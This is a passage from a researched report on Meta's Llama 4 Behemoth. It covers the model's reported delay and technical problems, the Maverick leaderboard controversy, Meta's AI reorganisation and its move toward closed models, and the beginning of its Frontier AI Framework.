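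It is also unclear how much training remained. Meta described fine-tuning Behemoth in the past tense. It had thrown out 95% of the example answers it would normally have used, compared with about half for the smaller models, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. It had also rebuilt the software for this stage to handle a model of that size. So Meta must already have had a version of Behemoth that it could tune and test. It may have been continuing the main training run or trying to improve the fine-tuning.

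Zuckerberg came closer to promising open weights in his video. He said that "the best small, mid-size, and potentially soon frontier" models would be open source, according to Slashdot's *In 'Milestone' for Open Source, Meta Releases New Benchmark-Beating Llama 4 Models*. The frontier model was presumably Behemoth, since he told Patel a few weeks later that it would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". The word "potentially" makes its open release a hope rather than a commitment. He also repeated Meta's general goal of building the world's leading AI and open-sourcing it, but he didn't tie that goal to any one model.

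He was more definite about the reasoning model. Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* reported that he promised news of it within a month. SiliconANGLE (2025) speculated that Meta might well release Behemoth on 29 April at LlamaCon, the company's first conference for Llama developers.

### LlamaCon

Meta released no new models at LlamaCon. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, showed a picture of a heavily muscled llama to represent Behemoth, which Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) said had "yet to be released". He also mentioned future updates to Llama 4 but gave no dates. The reasoning model didn't appear either. Christian Winkler, in *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, suggested that people who wanted one could try Qwen3, from China's Alibaba.

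Meta's main announcements were a standalone Meta AI app and the Llama API, a service that let developers use Meta's models without hosting them. The API, which opened as a limited free preview, gave Meta a way to offer developers a large model while keeping its weights private.

Zuckerberg discussed Behemoth in more detail in a second interview with Patel, published the same day. He described Meta's general practice as building what it wanted and then open-sourcing it. He then said Behemoth was "coming up" and compared the plans for Llama 4 with the previous year, when Meta had released smaller models first and the 405B three months later. These remarks are good evidence that he still expected to release Behemoth in some form.

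But he did not seem sure what outsiders would do with Behemoth. He said Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to fine-tune it and was now trying to work out how the average developer could use it. His answer was distillation, which he later called "the whole value" of a model like Behemoth. He had said much the same about the 405B, but its 8-bit version at least fitted on one server.

Patel asked whether Meta might stop building its own open models if other companies were publishing good ones. Zuckerberg replied that Meta needed models designed for its own products, and he worried that competitors were publishing weights only because Meta did and might stop if Meta stopped. At the end of April 2025, he was still arguing for open release and had not named a safety concern or a change of strategy as a reason to hold Behemoth back. Later in the interview, he said that as chief executive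 he was generally the one who judged when something was good enough to ship.

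## May 2025: the reported delay and Behemoth's performance problems

On 15 May 2025, about two weeks after LlamaCon, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was postponing Behemoth because its engineers could not make it good enough.

### The Journal's report

According to the Journal's sources, Meta first scheduled Behemoth internally for April, in time for LlamaCon, then moved the date to June, and later to autumn or beyond. Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) attributed the delay to "concerns about its capabilities", meaning that the model might not be capable enough. Engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth significantly, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a public release.

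The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* reported that some developers also worried Behemoth's performance in practice would not match Meta's claims that it beat rival models. Senior executives blamed the team that had built the Llama 4 models. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) added that Meta was considering "significant management changes" in the group responsible. Meta planned to spend up to $72 billion on capital projects that year, mostly for AI. Its shares fell more than 3% on the day of the report.

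The Journal also reported that 11 of the 14 researchers behind the first Llama model had left Meta, and that a different team had developed the more recent versions. The departures alone probably explain little. If the newer team also built Llama 3, as the Journal's account implies, it had already produced the 405B without most of the original researchers.

All of this came from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to the Journal. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they were summarising the Journal's article, so their coverage doesn't confirm it independently. Nusca (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a release date. The company had said only that Behemoth was still training, so outsiders knew about the missed deadlines solely through the Journal's sources.

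Some public evidence fits the Journal's report. At the end of April, Zuckerberg's comparison with the 405B implied a release around July, close to the June target in the report. Meta's own benchmarks showed only a small gap between Behemoth and Maverick, which makes the staff's doubts understandable. Behemoth was far ahead of the 405B, though, so the doubts make most sense if the "earlier versions" included Maverick or previous versions of Behemoth.

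### SemiAnalysis's account of the training run

In July 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centres, published a much more technical explanation. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) treated Behemoth as a failed training run and blamed its attention design, a change in how it matched tokens with experts, the quality of its data and poor preparation. (This is Dylan Patel, not Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Zuckerberg.) They introduced these causes with "we believe", named no sources for them and gave no measurements from the run.

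Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A text of 16 tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 comparisons. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks of fixed length and compares each token only with itself and the earlier tokens in its block. With blocks of four tokens, the same text needs 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 40 comparisons.

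The saving creates a problem at block boundaries. Token 5 starts the second block, so it cannot use tokens 1 to 4. Some other models use a sliding window, in which each token can look back a fixed distance. With a window of four tokens, token 5 can still use tokens 2, 3 and 4, and the total rises only to 58 comparisons.

Behemoth also had some layers with full attention, which could carry information between blocks, but Patel and colleagues thought these were not enough. They argued that the design particularly hurt reasoning, because a model working through a hard problem may write a chain of thought longer than one block and then have trouble using its earlier steps. They also believed that Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

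Some indirect evidence supports this. Lockwood quotes Meta's launch post describing "interleaved attention layers without positional embeddings" as a key innovation of Llama 4. Positional embeddings encode each token's position in the text, so Llama 4 did mix different kinds of attention layer. Scout and Maverick also did badly on long texts. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported results from Fiction.live, which tests whether models can follow complicated stories. At 120,000 tokens, Maverick was 28.1% accurate and Scout 15.6%, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

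But Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model without chunked attention. Meta's models were apparently already weak on long texts, so chunked attention may not be the cause. The tests also took place within days of the release, when Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, was attributing uneven quality to services that had not yet set up the models properly.

Combining local and full attention isn't necessarily a mistake either. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts that alternates between the two. But local attention can mean a sliding window, so the example doesn't show that Meta's fixed blocks were a good choice.

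The argument about experts concerns the router, which scores how well each token suits each expert. Token-choice routing, the usual method, sends each token to its highest-scoring experts. Popular experts may then receive too many tokens while others get too little training. Expert-choice routing, which Google introduced in 2022, instead assigns each expert its highest-scoring tokens. With eight tokens, four experts and an average of one expert per token, every expert gets exactly two tokens.

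Expert choice spreads the work evenly across the processors. Meta had good reason to want this, because it reported 390 trillion operations per second for each processor, only about a fifth of an H100's theoretical maximum for 8-bit arithmetic. But some tokens may get several experts while others get none.

Expert choice also causes problems when people use the finished model. During training, the router can compare all the tokens in a large batch, including later ones in the same passage. The finished model generates one token at a time, so the router has no later tokens to compare. Developers therefore usually finish training with token choice. Patel and colleagues wrote that Meta switched partway through, which they considered normal, but that the resulting drop in performance left Behemoth "meaningfully worse" than a model trained with token choice throughout.

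The mechanism is plausible, but there is no public evidence for the size of the drop, which is what matters. Measuring it would require comparing two training runs that differed only in routing. Meta has published no such comparison, and outsiders cannot examine Behemoth's weights. Maverick's use of token choice doesn't settle the question either, since a model that had switched to token choice would also end up using it.

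Patel and colleagues wrote that Meta had been using public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and switched during the training run to pages from its own web crawler. They thought such data was generally better, but said the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates. They also said Meta, unlike other leading developers, did not train on YouTube videos, which include many useful lectures.

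Their estimate that Behemoth needed "3-4x order of magnitude" more tokens than the 405B's 15 trillion is hard to believe. Three or four times as many would be 45 to 60 trillion, whereas Meta had described its overall data as "more than 30 trillion". Three or four orders of magnitude more would be at least 15,000 trillion, far beyond anything Meta reported. The mistake doesn't show that the rest of the account is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the details as established.

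The criticism of Meta's preparation may be the most important. Developers normally test design changes one at a time on small models, then check that the benefits persist on larger ones. According to SemiAnalysis, Llama 4 researchers pursued competing ideas without leaders who could choose between them, and some design choices went into the model without proper tests. If so, poor preparation could also explain why Meta didn't discover problems with attention or routing before the main run.

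This fits the Journal's report that executives blamed the Llama 4 team, although both accounts may have come from some of the same people. It also does not establish how bad Behemoth was. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that Meta had distilled it into Scout and Maverick. They thought these smaller models had avoided some of its design flaws, though neither was the best model of its size.

### The Maverick leaderboard episode

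People had begun to distrust Meta's benchmark claims in April, because of Maverick. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. It calculates scores from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two models' scores determines how often one should beat the other. On the scale that LMArena uses, leaving ties aside:

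chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, while a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

Maverick entered the LMArena leaderboard in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version there, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one developers could download. Meta had tuned it for conversation. In the more than 2,000 of its comparisons that LMArena released, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

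The Decoder recorded how its position changed. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers.

| Version of Maverick | LMArena rank in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2nd |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
| Public | 32nd |

Style control lowered the experimental version's rank by only three places. The public version ranked much lower than that, so either style control doesn't account for much of what voters liked, or the two versions differed in more than presentation.

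Meta had disclosed that it used an "experimental chat version", but LMArena thought Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to update the rules. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version for developers to adapt. The Verge noted in its report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

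Al-Dahle also denied a more serious allegation that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test questions. He wrote that this was "simply not true and we would never do that".

The public version of Maverick was a competitive model despite ranking 32nd, though it was weaker than Meta's leaderboard result had suggested. The Decoder noted that score differences on LMArena were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests, Maverick initially scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just behind GPT-4o at 50, while DeepSeek's V3 led with 53.

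At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private models on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. The total was 43 when it included the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested the next most on the main leaderboard, with 10.

A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best result will tend to get an inflated score, even if the versions are equally good. Every measured score includes some luck, and the highest one probably had more of it than the others. If β̂₁ to β̂ₙ are the measured scores of n versions, with n at least 2, the expected value of the highest is greater than the expected value of any single score:

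E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small image-reading model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, now called Arena, disputed how much this mattered. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It also objected to a simulation in which testing many versions added about 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

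Arena was probably right to doubt the 100-point figure. The paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Luck is a secondary issue for Maverick. If Meta's private versions really differed, the votes could show the company which style people preferred. Arena thought it was good to help developers find their best model, which is reasonable if they then release that model. Arena also said that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but Meta had not released the version of Maverick that ranked second.

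Willison was disappointed that Arena's response did not address developers hiding the scores of model versions they discard. Singh and colleagues had no access to those scores for Meta's private models, so they could not show that the experimental Maverick had scored highest in Meta's tests.

### LeCun's remarks on Llama 4

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in an interview the Financial Times published in January 2026. Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, quotes him as admitting that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He may have meant only the experimental Maverick, or other published scores as well. Either way, his accusation is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can pick a favourable version for each test without training on the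 test questions.

LeCun's testimony is probably second-hand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* noted that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, introducing a later interview, said he had no technical influence on Llama. He was also leaving Meta to start a company based on a different approach to AI, and considered large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

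LeCun was better placed to describe the reaction inside the company. He said Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". The Journal had reported similar frustration among executives, citing anonymous sources, although LeCun was talking about Llama 4 in general and not specifically about Behemoth.

LeCun complained that the product teams ignored his researchers' new ideas and chose things that were "essentially safe and proved", whereas Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis accused the Llama 4 team of putting insufficiently tested ideas into the model. Both could be right, since a team under pressure to deliver might turn down unfamiliar research and still test its own changes badly. LeCun said that Zuckerberg had pressed the group to speed up, and that communication had broken down as a result.

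The Maverick episode is a reason to be cautious about Behemoth's published results, because Meta had just advertised a ranking that its downloadable model could not match. It is not direct evidence that Behemoth was weak or that Meta inflated its scores, which came from standard tests rather than LMArena votes. The episode also made releasing Behemoth riskier for Meta. Outsiders with enough hardware could have used the weights to check the April claims, and some of Meta's developers reportedly expected the model to fall short.

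### Other large models that fell short

Other companies had trouble with large models too. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had intended to call one model GPT-5 but released it as GPT-4.5, and gave the GPT-5 name to a later reasoning model. Anthropic had said Claude 3.5 Opus was "coming soon", but never released it.

Even a company with a strong record could misjudge a large training run. Patel and colleagues described such a setback in OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5. OpenAI was measuring the model's progress on the company's private code, which it believed was absent from the training data, so good results seemed to show that the model could handle unfamiliar code. Partway through the run, OpenAI discovered that some of the private code was copied from public sources, and the model was reproducing passages it had memorised.

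Some observers suspected that the problem extended beyond Meta. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a data scientist at New York University, told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs, all the models". *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) also reported his remark. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, suggested to SiliconANGLE that developers might be running short of data or reaching the limits of the transformer, the basic design of these models. He added that Meta's management changes could also be affecting its progress.

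Behemoth is weak evidence for a general limit on scaling, because it probably used only one to two times the training compute of the 405B. Progress also continued. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis's follow-up, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), described reinforcement learning as the most important way to make models more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic were leading the field, and Meta was still trying to catch up.

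The Decoder gave a more convincing explanation in 2025. Meta appeared to have missed the shift by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to hybrid reasoning models, which can either answer quickly or work through a problem first. A very large conventional model is less attractive when a smaller one can get better results by spending longer on an answer. This was a problem for every developer, but Anthropic could offer customers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid reasoning model, in place of 3.5 Opus, while Meta still had no reasoning model.

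Behemoth's size did not rule out an open release either. By 2026 DeepSeek had published the weights of V4-Pro, which Digital Applied's *MoE Architecture in 2026* (2026) lists at 1.6 trillion parameters, not far below Behemoth's nearly 2 trillion. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of them per token, about a sixth of Behemoth's 288 billion, so it needs much less computation to run. The comparison suggests that a model with Behemoth's total size could be worth publishing if it performed well enough to justify the computation it required.

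Meta's trouble was therefore partly an industry problem, but Meta had made it worse by publicising Behemoth before the model was ready. OpenAI could release a less impressive model under a more modest name, and Anthropic had published no scores for 3.5 Opus to defend. But Zuckerberg had already called Behemoth the highest-performing base model in the world. By mid-May, if the Journal's sources were right, some of the people working on it doubted that the finished model would justify that claim.

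## June to December 2025: the new superintelligence lab and the move towards closed models

Meta's first reorganisation after the Journal's report was modest, with no job cuts or executive departures. *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (Axios, 27 May 2025) described a split into two teams, one for products such as the Meta AI assistant and another, AGI Foundations, for the Llama models and related technology. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had defended Llama 4 in public a few weeks earlier, became co-leader of AGI Foundations. Five weeks later Zuckerberg put both teams under a new boss from another company.

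### Scale AI and the founding of the lab

In mid-June Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and recruited Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as O'Brien reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (2025). Scale was best known for labelling training data, and its customers included Google and OpenAI. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so it gave Meta little formal control over Scale. Meta therefore probably paid much of the price to recruit Wang.

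On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that all of Meta's AI work would move into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as chief AI officer. He called Wang the "most impressive founder of his generation", according to Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025). Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but Bloomberg's article also included AI that only matches it. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, called the plan a risky bet on capital, talent and computing power.

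Zuckerberg led much of the recruitment himself. By mid-August, Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from rivals, including more than 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025). Some pay packages were worth at least $100 million.

Most of these people came from companies that keep their strongest models closed, and they hadn't built Behemoth. So they had less reason than the Llama developers to defend the model or the policy of releasing weights openly, though we can't tell from this what each of them thought about open weights.

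### The New York Times report of July 2025

On 14 July, two weeks after the memo, Eli Tan reported in the New York Times that a small group of the lab's top members, including Wang, had talked the previous week about abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Tan attributed this to two people with knowledge of the matter. The technology writer Siegler quoted the main passage of Tan's report in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*.

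*Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the same article, says that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance. The teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests on it after Meta announced the new lab. The discussions about moving to a closed model were preliminary, and any change of strategy would need Zuckerberg's approval.

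Meta said in April that it hadn't released Behemoth because the model was still training. If Tan's sources were right, that reason no longer applied by mid-July. The reported performance problems came first, then the new lab, and then the end of testing. So Wang and his recruits can't have caused the original delay, though they may well have ended the effort to rescue the model.

The end of testing suggests that Meta no longer planned to release Behemoth, because a developer that still meant to publish the model would have wanted to know whether it was improving and whether it was safe. It also makes danger a less likely explanation, since a worrying safety result would normally lead to more tests. Both inferences are tentative because it is unclear whether the tests measured performance, safety or both.

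The group was considering two separate changes, dropping Behemoth and keeping its successor closed. Meta had opened a preview of its Llama API in April, so if it had objected only to publishing Behemoth's weights, it could have kept them private and offered the model through the API. Instead, the lab's leaders discussed abandoning Behemoth. That suggests they thought the model wasn't good enough, or at least not good enough to justify the cost of serving it.

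A Meta spokesperson told the New York Times, in a statement Siegler also reproduced, "Our position on open source AI is unchanged." The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open-source models, had not released everything it had developed in the past, and expected to continue training "a mix of open and closed models". In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not mention Behemoth or deny that the discussions had taken place.

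Siegler called this spin. He thought a closed flagship would be a massive change from the strategy in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, though perhaps the right one. The spokesperson was right that Meta had withheld models before, including the 34B version of Llama 2, and Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. But Meta had published the largest model in both the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 releases, so keeping the next flagship closed would have been a change in practice, even if it fitted Zuckerberg's past caveats.

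Siegler noted that Kalley Huang of The Information had backed up the report, and he suspected that people inside Meta were leaking the story to pressure the company to stay open. If so, the sources had an interest in making the change look imminent, and the report may have overstated how close Meta was to a decision in July. The poor test results are less doubtful, because the Journal had already reported them in May.

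Zuckerberg was still talking about Llama on the quarterly results call of 30 July. He said Meta was making progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while working on its next generation of models, according to Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*. He published his letter about being careful what to open-source the same day.

### The break-up of the Llama teams

On 19 August the New York Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was developing a new model from scratch, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Five weeks earlier, the newspaper had reported only preliminary discussion of such a move. Notebookcheck's *Meta splits its superintelligence labs into four units amid a strategy reboot*, which also drew on the New York Times, attributed the decision to disappointing tests.

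Meta was also considering other companies' models for its products, which suggests that it had no finished model of its own that it trusted. This is weaker evidence about Behemoth, whose size made it a poor fit for consumer products anyway.

The news came out as Wang divided the lab into four groups. Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* had reported the plan in advance, citing three people familiar with it. Three of the groups covered research, products and infrastructure. Research stayed with FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's long-standing laboratory, which until then had worked more like an academic institute. Wang led the fourth group, TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), which was responsible for training Meta's largest models.

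In his memo, Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, the team responsible for Llama since May. Glover wrote that its members would move to products, infrastructure and FAIR, and noted that the memo didn't list TBD Lab as a destination. The new recruits went to TBD Lab, and PYMNTS's *Meta's New TBD Lab to Lead Development of Next Llama* reported that many of them were already leading work on the next version of Llama. Capital Brief relayed a list of expected team leaders who had previously worked at Google, Apple and OpenAI.

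Some of the people who had built Behemoth may have moved to the new lab, but as a group they were no longer in charge of Meta's largest models. Nobody in the new structure was responsible for finishing Behemoth.

Wang acknowledged in the memo that reorganisations can be disruptive, but argued that the right structure would let Meta reach superintelligence faster. Notebookcheck reported that Meta's leaders described the reorganisation as the last big structural change for a while. Two months later, on 22 October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the lab. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quoted another memo, in which Wang wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

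Meta confirmed the cuts, according to *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), an Associated Press story in Virginia Business. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, the three areas to which Wang had moved the AGI Foundations staff in August. TBD Lab, which had replaced the former Llama developers, lost nobody and kept hiring. It isn't clear from the story how many of those developers lost their jobs.

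Yann LeCun announced his departure soon afterwards. He had long argued publicly that the winning AI platform would be open, so Meta lost one of its most senior advocates of open release while it was deciding what to do with its next model.

### Avocado, the successor

That model had the code name Avocado. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta expected to introduce it the following spring and might keep it closed in order to sell access. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. They also described Wang as an advocate of closed models, according to the Los Angeles Times version of the article, Wagner and Griffin's *Inside Meta’s gamble on monetizable AI tech* (2025).

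CNBC published a similar report. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* noted that both outlets had written only that the model "could" be proprietary. Headlines about Meta abandoning open source were therefore stronger than the evidence supported in December 2025, even if they turned out to be right about Meta's direction.

Wagner and Griffin also reported that TBD Lab was training Avocado by distilling from other companies' models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, which all have open weights. TBD Lab may also have used Behemoth, which had been Maverick's teacher, but it would have had less need for the other companies' models if Behemoth had been a much better teacher than they were.

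It also meant that Meta was benefiting from its rivals' open releases while considering whether to stop making its own. The Decoder also considered the use of Qwen awkward because Zuckerberg had warned about censorship in Chinese models.

Meta also delayed Avocado. It had planned to launch the model by the end of 2025 but moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Meta reportedly delays Llama successor, shifts to closed-source AI amid internal reorganization* (Chang and Hsiao), which cited CNBC. In March 2026, the New York Times reported another delay. *Meta Is Delaying Its ‘Superintelligent’ AI Model After Performance Issues* (Small, 2026) gave the new date as May at the earliest.

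Performance was again the reason for the delay. In internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing, Avocado beat Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5 but fell short of Gemini 3.0, which Google had released in November. According to The Decoder, Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but made no decision. Meta responded that updates were coming "very soon". MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* noted that The New York Times had three sources for the delay.

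Avocado came from a different team than Behemoth and was probably going to be closed, yet Meta still held it back when it compared badly with rivals. Meta was evidently willing to postpone a disappointing model even without concerns about open weights. However, Meta had published benchmark scores for Behemoth but not for Avocado, so it had no public claims about Avocado to live up to.

Zuckerberg had reorganised again in March, setting up an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer rather than to Wang. Fortune (2026) wrote that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets.

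On 6 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to offer open-source versions of its next models but that, as Wang had indicated, some of the largest would stay proprietary. Two days later, Meta unveiled Muse Spark, a closed model. In an accompanying technical post, Meta described rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up over the previous nine months, including the model architecture and how it prepared training data. The rebuild would have begun around July 2025, when testing of Behemoth reportedly stopped. Meta's description, as Fortune relayed it, doesn't mention Behemoth, but it fits the anonymous reports of a fresh start well.

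### Money and competitors

The best-reported commercial motive for closing the models was to sell access to them. Bloomberg reported this in December 2025, citing unnamed sources who were talking about Avocado.

Open weights make this kind of business difficult. Meta can set the price itself if it keeps the weights, but once it releases them, any cloud company can download the model and offer it to customers. Meta would then have to compete on price with firms that had paid nothing towards its training. The Llama licence's 700-million-user clause protected Meta only against the very largest of them.

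Zuckerberg had acknowledged this conflict in his 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. By late 2025 Meta also had much more money to recover. Besides paying for the Scale deal, it planned to spend $600 billion on AI over the following few years.

Meta could still earn a return without selling access. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that, according to analysts, investors mainly wanted better products that would keep people on Meta's apps and sell more advertising. An open model can improve Instagram just as well as a closed one. Meta therefore chose to pursue selling access without being forced to by its existing business.

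The other reported motive was that competitors were building on Meta's work. eWeek's *From ‘Llama’ to ‘Avocado’* (2025) cited a CNBC report that some at Meta were frustrated that Chinese laboratories had drawn on Llama's architecture. The New York Times had written in July that DeepSeek released its advanced chatbot partly thanks to Meta's open-source code. Siegler suggested that DeepSeek may have distilled Llama into something better.

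These claims describe different kinds of borrowing, and the evidence for them varies. DeepSeek certainly built some of the smaller models it published with R1 on Llama, and others on Qwen, as The Next Web (2026) noted. DeepSeek's model was the teacher there, and Llama was the student. Siegler suggested the reverse, with Llama as the teacher, but only as a possibility.

DeepSeek can't have copied Meta's whole architecture, because R1 is a mixture of experts and the Llama 3 models are dense. It could have reused individual components, but a competitor can learn those from a technical paper. Withholding the weights therefore wouldn't protect the components unless Meta also published less about how its models worked.

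Zuckerberg had accepted some of this in 2024, when Meta published the 405B and let developers use its outputs to improve other models. He hadn't planned for a competitor to overtake Meta while Meta kept paying for the training. The Next Web interpreted Meta's change of course as a reaction to events, beginning with DeepSeek's rise.

The competitive motive is harder to apply to Behemoth. A company worries about giving its model to competitors when the model is better than theirs, and by July 2025 reports described Behemoth as a disappointment. DeepSeek already had a model with similar scores in mathematics and science. Rivals might have learned something from Behemoth's weights, but they would have gained much more from those of a successful Meta flagship. The competitive and commercial motives better explain why Meta wanted its next model closed than why it dropped Behemoth.

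### The cost of running Behemoth

Behemoth's size might also have discouraged Meta from releasing it. This table compares its memory and arithmetic requirements with those of two models that Meta did release, assuming one byte per parameter and two operations per active parameter for each token.

| Model | Memory for the weights at 8 bits | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 gigabytes | 810 billion |
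| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 gigabytes | 34 billion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2,000 gigabytes | 576 billion |

Behemoth needs about 17 times as much arithmetic per token as Maverick but scored only slightly higher on benchmarks. That is a strong reason for Meta not to use it in its own products.

The cost of running Behemoth is a much weaker reason to withhold the weights, because whoever downloads them pays for the computers. Behemoth also needs less arithmetic per token than the 405B, which Meta released even though it knew that most developers would struggle to run it. The main obstacle for outsiders would have been memory, since Behemoth needs about five times as much as the 405B. Fewer people could have used the model, so Meta would have benefited less from outsiders building tools around it.

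Accounts of the New York Times reports from July and August attribute the decision on Behemoth to poor results and don't mention running costs. Siegler wrote that Meta had apparently asked partners to help pay for Llama and that none agreed, but this concerned the expense of developing the models. It is plausible that running costs contributed, but this is an inference from Behemoth's design. They probably mattered most in combination with its performance, because a clearly better model would have been worth more hardware.

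### Behemoth's last traces

The clearest account of Behemoth's end is an August 2025 New York Times report of an internal decision at Meta, which had announced the model publicly. The model's official status was still unclear in December 2025, eight months after the announcement. Engadget then described it as "delayed for months", not cancelled, and recalled the discussions about abandoning it.

In August 2026 Siegler mentioned Behemoth again while discussing Watermelon, the code name of a more advanced model that Meta was developing. He wrote that nobody ever saw Behemoth "in the wild", and gave it as an example of the trouble Meta had caused itself by talking about models before they were ready. He added that Meta would offer only vague hints about Watermelon.

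## Whether Meta gave a safety reason for withholding Behemoth

When Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, it had a written policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release. It had none a year earlier, when Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Zuckerberg that Meta write down in advance which findings would stop a release. In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies agreed on around the time of an AI summit in Seoul. It published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025 to meet those commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds.

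### The Frontier AI Framework

In version 1.1 of the framework, Meta (2025) names six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. It chose outcomes that were plausible, devastating, out of reach with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

| Outcome | What would happen | Example of an ability the model would need |
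|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | Solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional |
| Cyber 2 | AI finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | Reliably exploiting flaws in complex real-world code |
| Cyber 3 | AI runs long scams that cause widespread economic damage | Carrying out long tasks on the web alone |
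| Chemical and biological 1 | People with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact | Graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry |
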